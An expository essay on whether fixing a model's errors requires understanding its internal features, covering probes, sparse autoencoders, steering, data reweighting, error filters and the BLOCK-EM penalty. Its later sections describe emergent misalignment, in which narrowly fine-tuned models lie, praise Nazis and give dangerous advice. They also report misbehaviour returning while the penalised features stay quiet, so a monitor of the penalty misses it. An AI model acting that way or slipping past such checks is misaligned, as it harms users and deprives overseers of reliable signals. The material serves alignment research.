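# Whether correcting a model's errors requires understanding its internal features

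## What it takes to correct a model's error

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the program's outputs are good enough. Nobody writes down the rules the network uses to reach an answer, and its developers almost never know them. Interpretability researchers try to find these rules. Interpretability is also the property they aim for, which *Interpretability in Data-Centric ML*, a set of MIT course notes, defines as the degree to which a human can understand the cause of a model's decision. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a younger branch of the field, look for that cause in the network's internal computation.

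Developers have long corrected models without understanding their internal features. They collect wrong answers, train the model on right ones and test it again. In a newer method, a developer finds a pattern inside the network that accompanies wrong answers and trains against it, without working out what the pattern represents. Some researchers regard this as ordinary engineering. Others think people shouldn't rely on a correction that no one understands, particularly in medicine or lending, or in systems whose worst faults may never show up in a test.

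### Inside a model that adds

Addition is a good task for studying such corrections because the right answer is never in dispute. Language models have also been surprisingly bad at it. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested leading models of 2025 on sums of numbers up to 100 digits long, and accuracy dropped well below 100% for every model except one that could run its own code.

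A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words or single digits) and produces the next token. Given "327+471=", it passes the tokens through a stack of layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers for each token. These numbers, called *activations*, change with the input, unlike the model's weights.

One can treat the activations at a layer as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A *feature* is a direction in that space, or a single unit of the network, that responds to some pattern in the input, whether or not people can name the pattern. Sometimes they can. For example, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a feature in Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku that is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. On 36 + 59, this feature pushes the answer towards a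 final 5 while a less precise set of features puts the total near 92, and together they produce 95.

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict a label from a model's activations. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, recorded the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, at the equals sign of three-digit sums, just before the model answered. They trained one probe on those activations, labeling each sum by whether the first digit of the model's answer was right or wrong. Most of the detectors they built this way or in similar ways were more than 90% accurate on data where guessing would score 50%. The researchers could train the probe that directly predicted right or wrong without identifying what in the activations it relied on.

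Probes need labels. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) does without them. It is a second network that rewrites each activation vector $x$ as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary, and each entry is a *latent*. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, give the standard form:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{dec}}\,z$$

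Here $z$ lists how active each latent is, $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one latent's direction in activation space. Training minimises $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second drives most entries of $z$ to zero. Researchers hope that each rarely active latent will match one idea a person could recognise, but the formula doesn't require this.

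*Steering* means adding a chosen direction $v$ to a model's activations, so that $h$ becomes $h + \alpha v$, and observing the effect on the output. The weights don't change. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3-4B, a small open model, while it added three ten-digit numbers. Their direction was the difference between the average activations for cases with a carry of 1 and cases with a carry of 2. Adding a large enough multiple of it changed a 4 in the answer to a 5. To make such a change permanent, a developer has to alter the weights, for instance by adding a *penalty* on the chosen pattern to the training objective.

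### Five things a developer may know

A developer who wants to repair the adding model may know which answers are wrong (the labels), which feature accompanies the wrong answers (the correlate), whether changing that feature changes the answers (the lever), what the feature means (the meaning), and how the whole computation works (the mechanism). They can know the earlier items on this list without knowing the later ones.

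The *labels* depend on a human decision about what counts as an error. When the correct sum was 1234, Bie and colleagues accepted "1,234" and rejected "1 234", although many countries separate thousands with a space. They also accepted a reply that offered 1234 as a possibility and then settled on 9999. Sun and colleagues labelled only the hundreds digit for their detector, so a sum with the wrong units digit counted as right if its hundreds digit was correct. These choices are sensible for an experiment, but labelling errors in a summary of a patient's notes would require many more, and people would disagree about them.

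A developer can do a lot to correct a model's errors with labels alone. *Reinforcement learning* lets a model attempt problems and rewards it for correct answers, without anyone having to examine its internal features. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), this kind of training raised a model's first-try accuracy from 0.580 to 0.613, while probes detected no drift in its internal signals of three kinds of arithmetic error.

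Sun and colleagues' probe supplies a *correlate* of the model's errors, as does any SAE latent that is more active on wrong sums than on right ones. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by some thirty researchers, states in a heading that probes detect correlations "rather than causal variables". The correlate might accompany the errors only because both are associated with a third factor (a *confound*), such as the layout of the question.

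A feature can predict an error and influence the model's answer but still be a poor tool for correcting the error, so a developer has to change the feature to find out whether it helps. Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested this with Gemma 3 models on multiple-choice questions. Classifiers built on SAE latents predicted wrong answers moderately well, ranking a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one about 71% of the time. Changing selected latents one at a time, across the words of the question or the options, also shifted the model's preference between right and wrong answers more than changing random latents did. But it corrected the answer in only 0.189% of the trials that began wrong, compared with 0.058% for random latents.

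We know a feature's *meaning*, and so can call the feature *readable*, when we can state what it responds to and confirm this on new inputs. Lindsey and colleagues' "6 + 9" feature passes this test. It was active even on a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where no sum appears. The model was about to produce the year, and was in effect adding 36 to a year ending in 9 to get 1995. When the researchers swapped the feature for its "9 + 9" counterpart, the model produced 1998.

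The *mechanism* takes in more than any one feature. As Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, put it, an explanation has to cover both how a model represents a feature and how later components use it. Wen and colleagues offer an account on this scale, though they have not traced it through every component. Take 123 + 392 + 136. The tens column comes to 14 and the units column to 11, so the digits to the right of the hundreds contribute $1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51$, and the true carry is the whole-number part, 1. On their account the model holds a noisy version of that running value, $\Phi$, and rounds it down:

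$$\hat{c} = \lfloor \Phi + \varepsilon \rfloor$$

A little noise doesn't affect the digit when the value is 1.51, but when the value is 0.99 or 1.02, noise can push it across 1 and change the carry, which makes the digit wrong by one. Errors clustered near whole numbers, as the formula predicts.

In this case, understanding the mechanism improved the repair by less than half a percentage point. The model got 86.26% of digits right unaided and 89.56% with a correction built on the account of its mechanism, but simply overwriting its digit with the output of a probe trained on correct answers gave 89.13%. The account did help diagnose the errors, most of which involved the carry. In a separate test, giving the correction procedure the true carry brought accuracy to 96.0%, whereas giving it the true column sum brought it to only 90.5%. This diagnosis may not generalize far, because *Close enough?*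 (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) found that multiplication errors in small models do not follow the same pattern.

Only the meaning and the mechanism count as interpretability here. A developer can have the labels, the correlate and the lever while knowing the feature only as entry 20,417 in a dictionary. The lever is the closest to a borderline case, because it is causal knowledge about the inside of the network, but it doesn't explain why the change works. In *EIS II*, an essay on interpretability for engineers, Stephen Casper prefers a much broader usage that includes anything that helps to describe or debug a model, even a test score. That usage may suit engineers, but it makes correcting a model without interpretability impossible by definition.

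Understanding an error is also different from understanding a feature. Using only the models' outputs, Bie and colleagues attributed 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes and 62.9% of GPT-5's to either misaligned numbers or carrying errors.

### The claim

The claim examined here is that training a model against a feature that predicts its labelled errors can improve its performance, even if nobody knows what the feature means.

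Let $e = 1$ when an output is wrong. The feature predicts errors if $P(e=1)$ is higher when the feature is strongly active than when it is not, on examples that were not used to choose it. Training against the feature means changing the weights so that it activates less strongly or less often. Performance improves if $P(e=1)$ then falls on new inputs of the same kind.

The claim is deliberately limited to whether the method can work, not whether it usually will, so one clean success would establish it. It assumes the labels exist, so it does not cover finding mistakes that no one has labelled. It also leaves out any comparison with training on the same labels while ignoring the internals. Beating the uncorrected model is a low bar, and a developer choosing between the two methods would want to know which does better.

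Such features have uses besides training. Nakaya, Higuchi and Ishida (2026), in *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors*, use unnamed internal features to choose which images to label next. Detecting an error, however, seems to be much easier than repairing it. Sun and colleagues used their probe to flag suspect steps in word problems, then asked the model to redo them. Of the flagged steps, 178 were wrong and 22 were right. The model fixed at most 11.8% of the wrong ones, about 21 steps, and with most wordings of the request it left all 22 right ones intact. When Wen and colleagues tried re-prompting on their longer sums, the model corrected almost nothing.

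A feature may be unexplained because nobody has tried to interpret it, or because current methods cannot. The "6 + 9" feature looked baffling in a table of astronomical measurements until researchers worked out that the model was predicting the minute at which an observation would end. A developer who leaves such a feature uninterpreted saves some work and can still return to it if the correction causes problems. But Lindsey and colleagues' method leaves a remainder in the activations that its features fail to reproduce and that the researchers say they cannot interpret. The method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If a correction depends on something like this remainder, developers may be unable to interpret it later, at least with present tools. Evidence from features that nobody has tried to interpret does not automatically support the stronger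 claim that such a correction can work without understanding.

### Four tasks

"Correcting an error" can mean at least four things, and the knowledge that suffices for one may not suffice for another.

The narrowest task is to lower a measured error rate. For example, a model gets 14% of the digits wrong on a set of sums, and the developer wants to reduce that figure. Anyone can check the result by measuring the error rate again, without knowing how the developer lowered it.

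Errors that nobody has measured are harder to find because the labels don't cover them. A detector trained on mistakes in the hundreds digit won't necessarily catch mistakes in the units digit, and it is even less likely to catch errors in a different skill that the developer never thought to test.

Correcting an error also requires showing that the fix will hold on new inputs. The inputs a model receives in use differ from those in the test set, a difference known as *distribution shift*. Tests can provide some evidence that a fix will hold. Sun and colleagues' detectors, trained on bare sums, were still about 85% accurate on steps in word problems. But each such test covers one more kind of input, which someone must first think to test.

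The last task is to justify a decision to other people. Suppose a lender's model adds up an applicant's income wrongly and the lender refuses the loan. After the model is repaired, the applicant asks why the lender refused and whether the new decision is sound. "Latent 20,417 is less active than it was" may be true, but the applicant can't use it. What counts as an answer depends on who is asking. According to the MIT notes, a feature is interpretable only relative to the people who have to use it.

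### The case on each side

The case for correcting a model without understanding its features is that the error is the problem, and developers can measure whether it has gone away. Casper quotes the philosopher Maya Krishnan, who argues that interpretability is often "a means to a further end", and that treating it as the goal rules out other solutions before anyone has tried them. If developers had to explain every feature before changing it, known errors would remain in the meantime. The explanation might also be wrong, which would give developers a false sense of security while the model remained faulty.

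One argument for understanding a model's features is that labels cover only the mistakes somebody thought to look for, so a feature chosen to match them has the same gaps. Training against the feature may also remove the sign of the error without correcting the error itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Steven Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, warns that training against a detector of bad reasoning partly selects for bad reasoning that is harder to detect. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, would rely mainly on behavioural tests for now, but expects them to start failing as the stakes rise and the conditions become more adversarial. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that seeing inside a model would help to bound the errors it could make, including ones that no test has yet provoked.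 He adds that some decisions, such as mortgage assessments, must by law be explainable, so lowering a model's error rate would not be enough to make it legally usable for them.

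## Choosing training data by the model's own errors

The least invasive way to use an error pattern is to choose the model's next training examples based on it. The developer changes only the data and puts no penalty on the model's activations.

In *EIS II*, Stephen Casper uses a parable to argue for working on the data. It is based on a 2015 incident in which Google's photo software labelled Black people as gorillas. Two researchers, Alice and Bob, try to fix a classifier with this fault. Alice, an expert in mechanistic interpretability, identifies the neurons and weights that seem to process human and gorilla faces and publishes a detailed hypothesis with five types of evidence. When another researcher edits the model as the hypothesis suggests, the model starts classifying many gorillas as humans. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, looks through the training images, notices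 that hardly any show Black people, and suggests adding more and retraining. This mostly fixes the problem.

Casper invented the two researchers, so the parable isn't evidence of how often Bob's approach beats Alice's. The real case supports Bob's diagnosis more than his remedy. *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (New York Times, 2023) reported that two former Google employees also blamed a shortage of photos of Black people in the training data. But Google responded by stopping the app from labelling anything as a gorilla. Eight years later, Times reporters searched a collection that included gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees and orangutans, and the app found none of them. Google said it had diversified its image datasets in the meantime, but it never let users judge the result.

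Bob doesn't have to understand the network, but he does have to work out which images are missing, which can be hard. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a chest X-ray model that performed better for one sex than for the other. Rebalancing the data by sex didn't help. Researchers later found that the model was using chest drains and ECG wires as signs of disease, and that men and women had these in different proportions. When they balanced the test images for the devices, the gap disappeared. In the paper's own experiments, correcting for the wrong groups sometimes made a model perform worse than no correction at all. In Bob's case, the people the model failed happened to be the people missing from the data.

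### Training twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, used a model's mistakes to find the neglected examples automatically. They trained an ordinary model for a short time and collected the set $E$ of training examples that it got wrong. Then they trained a second model that gave those examples extra weight:

$$J = \lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell_i + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell_i$$

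Here $\ell_i$ is the model's loss on example $i$, and $\lambda$ sets how much more the earlier mistakes count.

In one of their tests, Waterbirds, a model must distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. Most of the training images show waterbirds against water and landbirds against land, so a model can do well by looking at the background. Waterbirds on land made up 1.2% of the training images but 19.1% of the first model's mistakes. Training twice raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 72.6% to 86.7%, while average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.3%. The gain barely changed when the researchers replaced each mistake with a random image from the same group, which suggests the mistakes were useful mainly because they showed which groups needed more weight.

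However, the method depends on settings such as how long to train the first model. Liu and colleagues chose them with a validation set, a separate batch of images in which people had labelled the background as well as the bird. When they chose the settings by average accuracy instead, accuracy on the worst group fell to 62.5%. On a second dataset, about celebrities' hair colour, it fell from 81.1% to 40.6%. The validation set could be small (119 images were enough for Waterbirds), but people had to know that backgrounds were the problem in order to label them.

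Later work confirmed this dependence. Alloula and colleagues found that, without group labels for validation, the method improved on ordinary training in only one of four datasets, a simple one made of coloured digits. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) compared a range of such methods and noted that all of them used group information to select the final model.

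Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023) argue in *Discovering Environments with XRM* that this defeats the purpose of discovering the groups automatically. Their alternative trains two networks on different halves of the data and trains each to reproduce the other's confident mistakes, which pushes both towards the misleading shortcut. Examples that either network gets wrong then form a separate group for a further round of training. On four standard datasets, accuracy on the worst group averaged 80.4% with these automatic groups, 80.6% with human labels and 67.3% with neither. On a dataset of coloured digits, one training method reached 69.7% with the automatic groups and 10.1% with the human ones, so people are not always the best judges of which pattern has misled a model. The correction can run without human group labels, but Pezeshki and colleagues needed them to calculate all of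 these scores.

*SwS* (2025) applies the same idea to language models. Its method collects the problems a model persistently fails during reinforcement learning and generates new training problems aimed at the same weaknesses.

### Predicting errors in unlabelled images

All of these methods find mistakes by comparing the model's outputs with known answers. If nobody has labelled the data yet, a developer has to predict where the mistakes will be, and here the model's internal features may help. Nakaya and colleagues tested this on object detectors, which draw boxes around the objects in an image and name them. People have to draw and name the boxes in the training images by hand, so it matters which images they label first. The method works in rounds:

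1. Train the detector on the images labelled so far, then run it on the unlabelled ones.
2. For each box the detector draws, estimate the probability of six outcomes: correct, wrong class, wrong location, both wrong, a duplicate of another box, or background mistaken for an object. The estimate uses the activations in and around the box as well as the detector's final outputs and the position and size of the box.
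3. Weight each type of error by its effect on average precision, a standard score that rewards a detector for finding objects without raising false alarms, and add up the results for each image.
4. Draw a batch of images at random. Replace up to half of them with similar images that have a clearly higher priority.
5. Label the batch, retrain the detector and start again.

The weight $w_t$ for an error of type $t$, and the total $B_i$ for image $i$, are

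$$w_t = \frac{\max(0, \Delta AP_t)}{N_t + 1}, \qquad B_i = \sum_{b}\sum_{t} w_t\, p_{t,b}$$

where $\Delta AP_t$ is the gain in average precision from correcting every error of that type, $N_t$ is the number of such errors, and $p_{t,b}$ is the estimated probability that box $b$ contains one. To get the final priority, the method uses a cautious estimate of $B_i$, lowers it where the detector has few correct examples of the same class to go on, and divides by the expected labelling effort.

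The estimator compresses the features into at most 64 components, and the method doesn't require anyone to interpret the features or the components. The researchers did have to understand the errors well enough to sort them into types.

They ran the method on everyday photographs and driving scenes, with two pairs of random seeds for each. In each of these four settings, they started with 5% of the images labelled and added 5% at a time until they reached 25%. That gave 16 conditions in which to compare the estimator with a version that had no access to internal features. The internal features helped identify errors in 15 of them. They consistently helped with duplicates, badly placed boxes and background mistaken for objects. For objects given the wrong class, the kind of mistake Google's app made, they helped in only 2 of the 16 conditions.

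Predicting errors is useful here only if it leads to a better detector. The table below gives average precision over the whole labelling process, in percentage points, for four of the six selection methods. "Rarity" picks the images whose internal features are least like those of the images already labelled. "Separate network" also picks unusual images but uses features from a different, pretrained model.

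| Setting | Nakaya and colleagues' method | Random | Rarity | Separate network | Rank of their method among six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, first seeds | 13.93 | 13.31 | 12.88 | 13.83 | 1st |
| Driving, second seeds | 13.25 | 13.18 | 12.13 | 13.71 | 2nd |
| Everyday, first seeds | 15.84 | 15.96 | 15.23 | 14.71 | 2nd |
| Everyday, second seeds | 15.74 | 15.54 | 14.85 | 14.35 | 1st |

Random selection is the natural baseline because it takes no extra work. The method's margins over it were 0.62, 0.07, −0.12 and 0.19 points, and only 0.62 and 0.19 were clearly above zero. Even those two are uncertain, because the researchers trained each combination once and their intervals cover only the choice of test images, not how much the results would vary if the training were repeated. The method also used 1,500 extra labelled images to fit and check its error estimator, which random selection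 didn't need. On the driving data, that is nearly half of what a whole round of labelling adds. In a further test on driving scenes with longer training, the method came first again, 0.77 points ahead of random selection.

### Do the internal features help?

In a more controlled comparison, Nakaya and colleagues started from the same detector and changed only the rule for prioritising images in one round. Selecting by rarity alone collected about 4% more errors than their own method on driving scenes and 0.3% more on everyday ones, but their method improved the detector more, by 0.31 and 0.63 points respectively. Evidently, the detector cannot always learn much from an image full of errors.

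This result supports weighting errors by their importance, but some of the method's advantage over rarity may have come from staying close to random selection. On the everyday images, the method replaced only 264 images in that round, or about 5% of the random draw, and random selection beat rarity in both of the everyday settings in the table.

Another part of the comparison casts doubt on the idea that using internal features leads to better choices of data. The researchers gave each box the internal features of a different box with the same predicted class and a similar size, then fitted the estimator again. This removed the information the features held about a particular image. On driving scenes, the detector trained with the shuffled features scored 0.095 points higher than the one trained with the real features. A version that used no internal features to estimate errors also scored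 higher than the one with real features, by 0.019 points. On everyday scenes, the real features gave the best results.

Differences this small could easily be noise. But if the features mattered much, shuffling them should have made the results worse on both datasets. Nakaya and colleagues accept that this comparison cannot separate the effects of the method's components. Their results are good evidence that internal features help predict a detector's errors, but much weaker evidence that choosing training data with them improves the detector.

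Two of the three researchers, Nakaya and Higuchi, work for Adansons Corp., which holds the copyright in the code and offers commercial licences for it. The paper discloses this and that the findings may go into future Adansons products. It does not claim an advantage in every setting.

The method also cannot prioritize an image for an object the detector misses altogether, because there is no box to assess. The image can still enter the training set through the random draw or because of its other boxes.

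Even so, this seems a fairly safe way to use features that nobody understands. People still label every selected image, so a misleading feature mostly wastes their time rather than training the detector on wrong answers. It could also skew the mix of images, so the method limits how far a batch can depart from a random one. The experiment is only indirect evidence about the claim on training against a feature, because the training objective doesn't penalize the detector for using the features that predicted its errors.

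### Filters that people can read

Patterns in a model's mistakes can also be written in a form that people can read. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (Kim, Berg-KirkPatrick and D'Antoni, 2026) introduces PALLA, an algorithm that produces short Python functions, or filters, to recognise a language model's invalid outputs. PALLA samples outputs from the model, and an outside checker, such as a compiler, picks out the invalid ones and groups them by cause. A second language model, GPT-5.4-mini, then writes filters for each group. PALLA keeps a filter if it catches invalid outputs and rejects no more than about 1% of valid ones.

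The filters run while the model is writing. When one detects a bad beginning, the system abandons the attempt and samples again. The weights and training data don't change, so the model is as error-prone as before and still needs the filters. Kim and colleagues suggest using the error patterns to build training sets, but leave that to future work.

The gains were sometimes large. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, the share of outputs that compiled in the programming language TypeScript rose from 16% to 70%, though each output took about ten times as many tokens. The model also solved more programming problems within ten attempts, reaching 29 out of 50, but none of the other four models solved more than two extra problems. The filters targeted code that would not compile, and code that compiles can still give the wrong answer. The method also needs many mistakes to learn from. Gemma 3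 12B already wrote valid TypeScript 95% of the time, and the few filters PALLA learned from its 25 failures caught only 4% of its invalid outputs.

Anyone who knows some Python can see what these filters match. One rejects programs that use any of three operators that don't exist in the language the model is writing, so it is obvious why it works. It accounted for about a third of the errors the filters caught in one model. Another rejects a molecule as soon as its written formula contains three carbonyl groups (a carbon atom double-bonded to an oxygen). PALLA learned this filter from molecules that scored poorly as potential drugs, but the code doesn't show why having three is a problem.

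A person could run the whole PALLA procedure without reading any of its filters, because an automatic test decides which ones to keep. Kim and colleagues say they are unfamiliar with molecular chemistry, and they present the molecule task as an example of what PALLA can do without expertise. The filters still raised the average drug-likeness score for three of the five models.

Reading a filter is more useful when someone wants to apply it to another model. One filter for Qwen2.5-1.5B rejects any TypeScript answer that begins with blank space. This works well for that model because its answers that began this way were almost always empty. But Gemma often starts valid answers with a new line, so the same filter would reject most of its answers. A programmer who read the filter could have predicted this problem, because blank space at the start doesn't stop TypeScript from compiling. Testing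 the filter on Gemma's valid answers would also have revealed the problem, but only if someone had thought to run that test.

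## Penalising internal features during training

Choosing training data doesn't stop a model from continuing to use the features that predicted its errors. A penalty on chosen features discourages this. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) tested such a penalty on language models. They found 20 SAE latents that drive a known failure and prevented most of the failure by penalising those latents during training, without working out what they represent.

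### A narrow lesson that spreads

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model to a particular job. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to write insecure code. According to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), the model then praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this failure *emergent misalignment*.

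Training data that looks harmless can cause emergent misalignment. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) note in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* that training on unpopular aesthetic preferences can do so, and that other researchers have produced the effect in models with only half a billion parameters. This is a problem for companies that let customers fine-tune their models, because a customer can cause it by accident.

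One explanation is that the model picks up a character along with the task. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, point out that Betley and colleagues generated their insecure code by asking for hidden, subtle vulnerabilities, as if written by someone concealing bad intentions. Every example contained both the task and the character, so training could not separate them. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as teaching material, the broad misbehaviour did not appear. Kaczér and colleagues list other explanations. Fine-tuning may erode a model's earlier safety training, and becoming generally misaligned may take smaller changes to the weights than misbehaving on a single topic.

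Labels on the training examples can't reveal this kind of error, because the model does exactly what its trainers ask on the training topic and the errors appear in its answers to other questions.

### Finding the features responsible

Ustaomeroglu and Qu first caused the failure on purpose by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model made by Meta, on 5,900 examples of bad financial advice. The original model gave no misaligned answers to their 29 test prompts on topics such as deception, power-seeking and illegal recommendations, while the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 40% of the time. Two other language models rated the severity of each answer from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counted as misaligned.

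The researchers now had one copy of the model from before the failure and one from after it. To compare them, they used an SAE with about 131,000 latents at the 20th of the model's 32 layers. They ran both copies on 44 prompts, none of which appeared in the final test, and calculated how far the average activation of each latent $k$ had shifted:

$$\Delta_k = \bar z_k^{\,\text{mis}} - \bar z_k^{\,\text{base}}$$

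They kept the 250 latents with the largest rises and the 250 with the largest falls.

A latent that shifted during fine-tuning may have accompanied the failure without causing it, so the researchers tested each of the 500 by steering. They pushed the original model in the direction the latent had moved and checked whether misaligned answers became more common (*induction*). Then they pushed the fine-tuned model the opposite way and checked whether misaligned answers became rarer (*repair*). These tests left at most 80 candidates.

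Steering too hard makes a model talk nonsense, and nonsense can look like a repair because it contains no harmful advice. For each remaining latent, the researchers therefore raised the steering strength in small steps and used the strongest setting that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. They scored the latent at that setting:

$$\text{score}(k) = \big[m_{\text{base}}(\alpha_{\text{ind}}) - m_{\text{base}}(0)\big] + \big[m_{\text{mis}}(0) - m_{\text{mis}}(\alpha_{\text{rep}})\big]$$

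Here $m$ is the percentage of misaligned answers and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. A latent that raises misalignment from 0% to 10% in the original model and lowers it from 40% to 26% in the fine-tuned one scores 24 points, the average score of the 20 latents they chose. For their main experiments, they required each latent to show some induction and some repair, then ranked the latents by repair alone. They noticed no meaningful difference between the two rules.

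### A penalty that works in one direction

With the 20 latents chosen, Ustaomeroglu and Qu went back to the original model and fine-tuned it again, this time with a penalty. Let $K^+$ be the latents whose rise goes with misalignment and $K^-$ the latents whose fall does. The penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{block}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\Big[\sum_{k\in K^+}\max\big(0,\, z_k - z_k^{\text{base}}\big)^2 + \sum_{k\in K^-}\max\big(0,\, z_k^{\text{base}} - z_k\big)^2\Big]$$

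and training minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\mathcal{L}_{\text{block}}$. The first term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, $z_k$ is the latent's activation at one token in the model under training, and $z_k^{\text{base}}$ is its activation in a frozen copy of the original model that reads the same text. The average runs over the tokens of the training answers.

Suppose a latent in $K^+$ has activation 0.4 in the original model. If fine-tuning raises it to 1.1, the penalty is $0.7^2 = 0.49$. If fine-tuning lowers it to 0.2, the penalty is zero. The rule is reversed for a latent in $K^-$, so the rise would have no penalty and the fall would have a penalty of $0.2^2 = 0.04$.

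The weight $\lambda$ has to be large because the penalty is an average over many tokens, most of which may show no harmful change. If only one token in a thousand shows the rise from 0.4 to 1.1, the average penalty is 0.00049. With $\lambda = 13{,}000$, this adds 6.37 to the loss.

The penalty only discourages further movement in the harmful direction. It doesn't push the model to use a latent less than the original did, so the latent can still serve any useful function it had before fine-tuning.

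### How well it works

For their main result, Ustaomeroglu and Qu took the latents they had found with financial advice and penalised them during fine-tuning in six other domains. The model was trained to give bad advice in five of these (health, careers, law, education and cars) and to write vulnerable code in the sixth. At $\lambda = 13{,}000$, misalignment fell by an average of 93% compared with fine-tuning without the penalty, so a model that misbehaved on 40% of prompts would instead do so on about 3%. Incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points, and in-domain performance fell by 4.14% in relative terms.

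The model's task in each domain was to give bad advice, so a 4.14% fall in performance means it did so slightly less reliably. Ustaomeroglu and Qu chose this setup because it is a demanding test. A penalty that stopped the model from learning would also prevent the misbehaviour from spreading, but it would fail on this measure.

The trade-off was less favourable on financial advice itself. A penalty strength of 1,000 cut misalignment from 40% to 21% with almost no loss of coherence. At 100,000, misalignment fell to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent. Freezing the layers above the 20th cut misalignment from 38% to 3%, while incoherence stayed near its starting level. The researchers repeated the procedure on a smaller Llama model and on Qwen-2.5-7B, with broadly similar results.

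These are good results from a small test. It has only 29 prompts, and one of the two scoring models also judged the answers used to choose the latents. The 93% figure comes from one of a range of settings the researchers tried on the same prompts, so it may be slightly inflated. They also describe a better variant with 42 latents, but report inconsistent results for it. At the same penalty strength, the gain in in-domain performance is 40.37% in one passage and 24.65% in a figure caption.

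Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared their penalty with four other defences:

- *KL regularisation* penalises any change in the probabilities the model gives to the next token.
- *Preventative steering* adds an undesirable direction to the activations during training, so that the weights don't have to move that way themselves.
- *Inoculation prompting* tells the model to misbehave during training, for a similar reason.
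- *Test-time steering* leaves training alone and adjusts the activations of the finished model.

BLOCK-EM gave a better balance of safety and in-domain performance than any of the four other methods. Kaczér and colleagues had already found weaknesses in three of them. KL regularisation made it harder for the model to learn an arithmetic task that differed from its previous behaviour, preventative steering could keep the model from learning at all under reinforcement learning, and inoculation prompting worked less well in a 7-billion-parameter model than in a 32-billion-parameter one.

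The comparison left out the method that did best in Kaczér and colleagues' tests, which uses no internal features. It mixes ordinary, harmless conversations into the training data, choosing those that an already misaligned model predicts much worse than an aligned one does. If the misaligned model's loss on an answer is 3 and the aligned model's is 2, the answer scores about $(3-2)/2 = 0.5$, and the method selects answers with high scores. It also discards refusals, which had made the model less coherent. BLOCK-EM therefore shows that a penalty on internal features can work, but not that it works better than the best available choice of training data.

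### Did anyone need to know what the latents meant?

Ustaomeroglu and Qu also tried penalising other latents. Penalising 20 random latents did not reduce misalignment. Penalising the 20 whose activations had shifted most, chosen without steering tests, reduced it partially but did much worse than the full procedure. Swapping some of the latents between $K^+$ and $K^-$ also weakened the effect, so the direction penalised for each latent matters.

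Misalignment dropped sharply once the penalty covered about 13 latents. The three latents added just before that drop had little effect on their own, which suggests that the failure depends on a group of features rather than on one or two.

In terms of the five things a developer may know, the latents with the largest shifts are correlates of the failure, and those that passed the steering tests are levers. Knowing the correlates gave part of the benefit, and knowing the levers gave most of it.

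The researchers did not use the meanings of the latents, and no step in their procedure required them. They call SAE latents interpretable in general and publish the index numbers of the ones they chose, but they don't say what any of these responds to. Language models scored the answers, and the researchers used the scores to decide which latents to keep. They suggest analysing the shortlisted latents more closely in future work.

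The researchers did need to know a good deal about the failure. Someone had to notice that narrow fine-tuning can have broad effects, write prompts that expose those effects, define what counts as misaligned, and train a misaligned copy of the model.

These latents may well be interpretable. Ustaomeroglu and Qu adapted their selection method from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which did interpret the latent that was best at steering its model towards misalignment. The paper named it the "toxic persona" latent because it activated most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. It also activated strongly on prompts that try to get round a model's safety training by assigning it a new character. Nobody tried to interpret BLOCK-EM's latents, so its success is little evidence about features that resist interpretation.

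The experiment nearly confirms the claim about training against an uninterpreted feature, since the penalty reduced errors on new prompts and nobody had interpreted the features. But the penalty prevented a failure rather than repairing a model that already had one. The researchers also chose the features for their causal effect, whereas the claim requires only that a feature predict errors. The partial success of the latents with the largest shifts fits the claim more closely.

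### Why the failure came back

All of these results come from a single pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu kept training, the misbehaviour gradually returned, even under strong penalties. After two passes at $\lambda = 3{,}000$, about 32% of answers were misaligned.

The penalised latents had not become active again. The penalty stayed near zero throughout, so a developer monitoring only the penalty would have concluded that the correction was still working. This fits Yudkowsky's warning that training against a detector partly selects for problems the detector misses.

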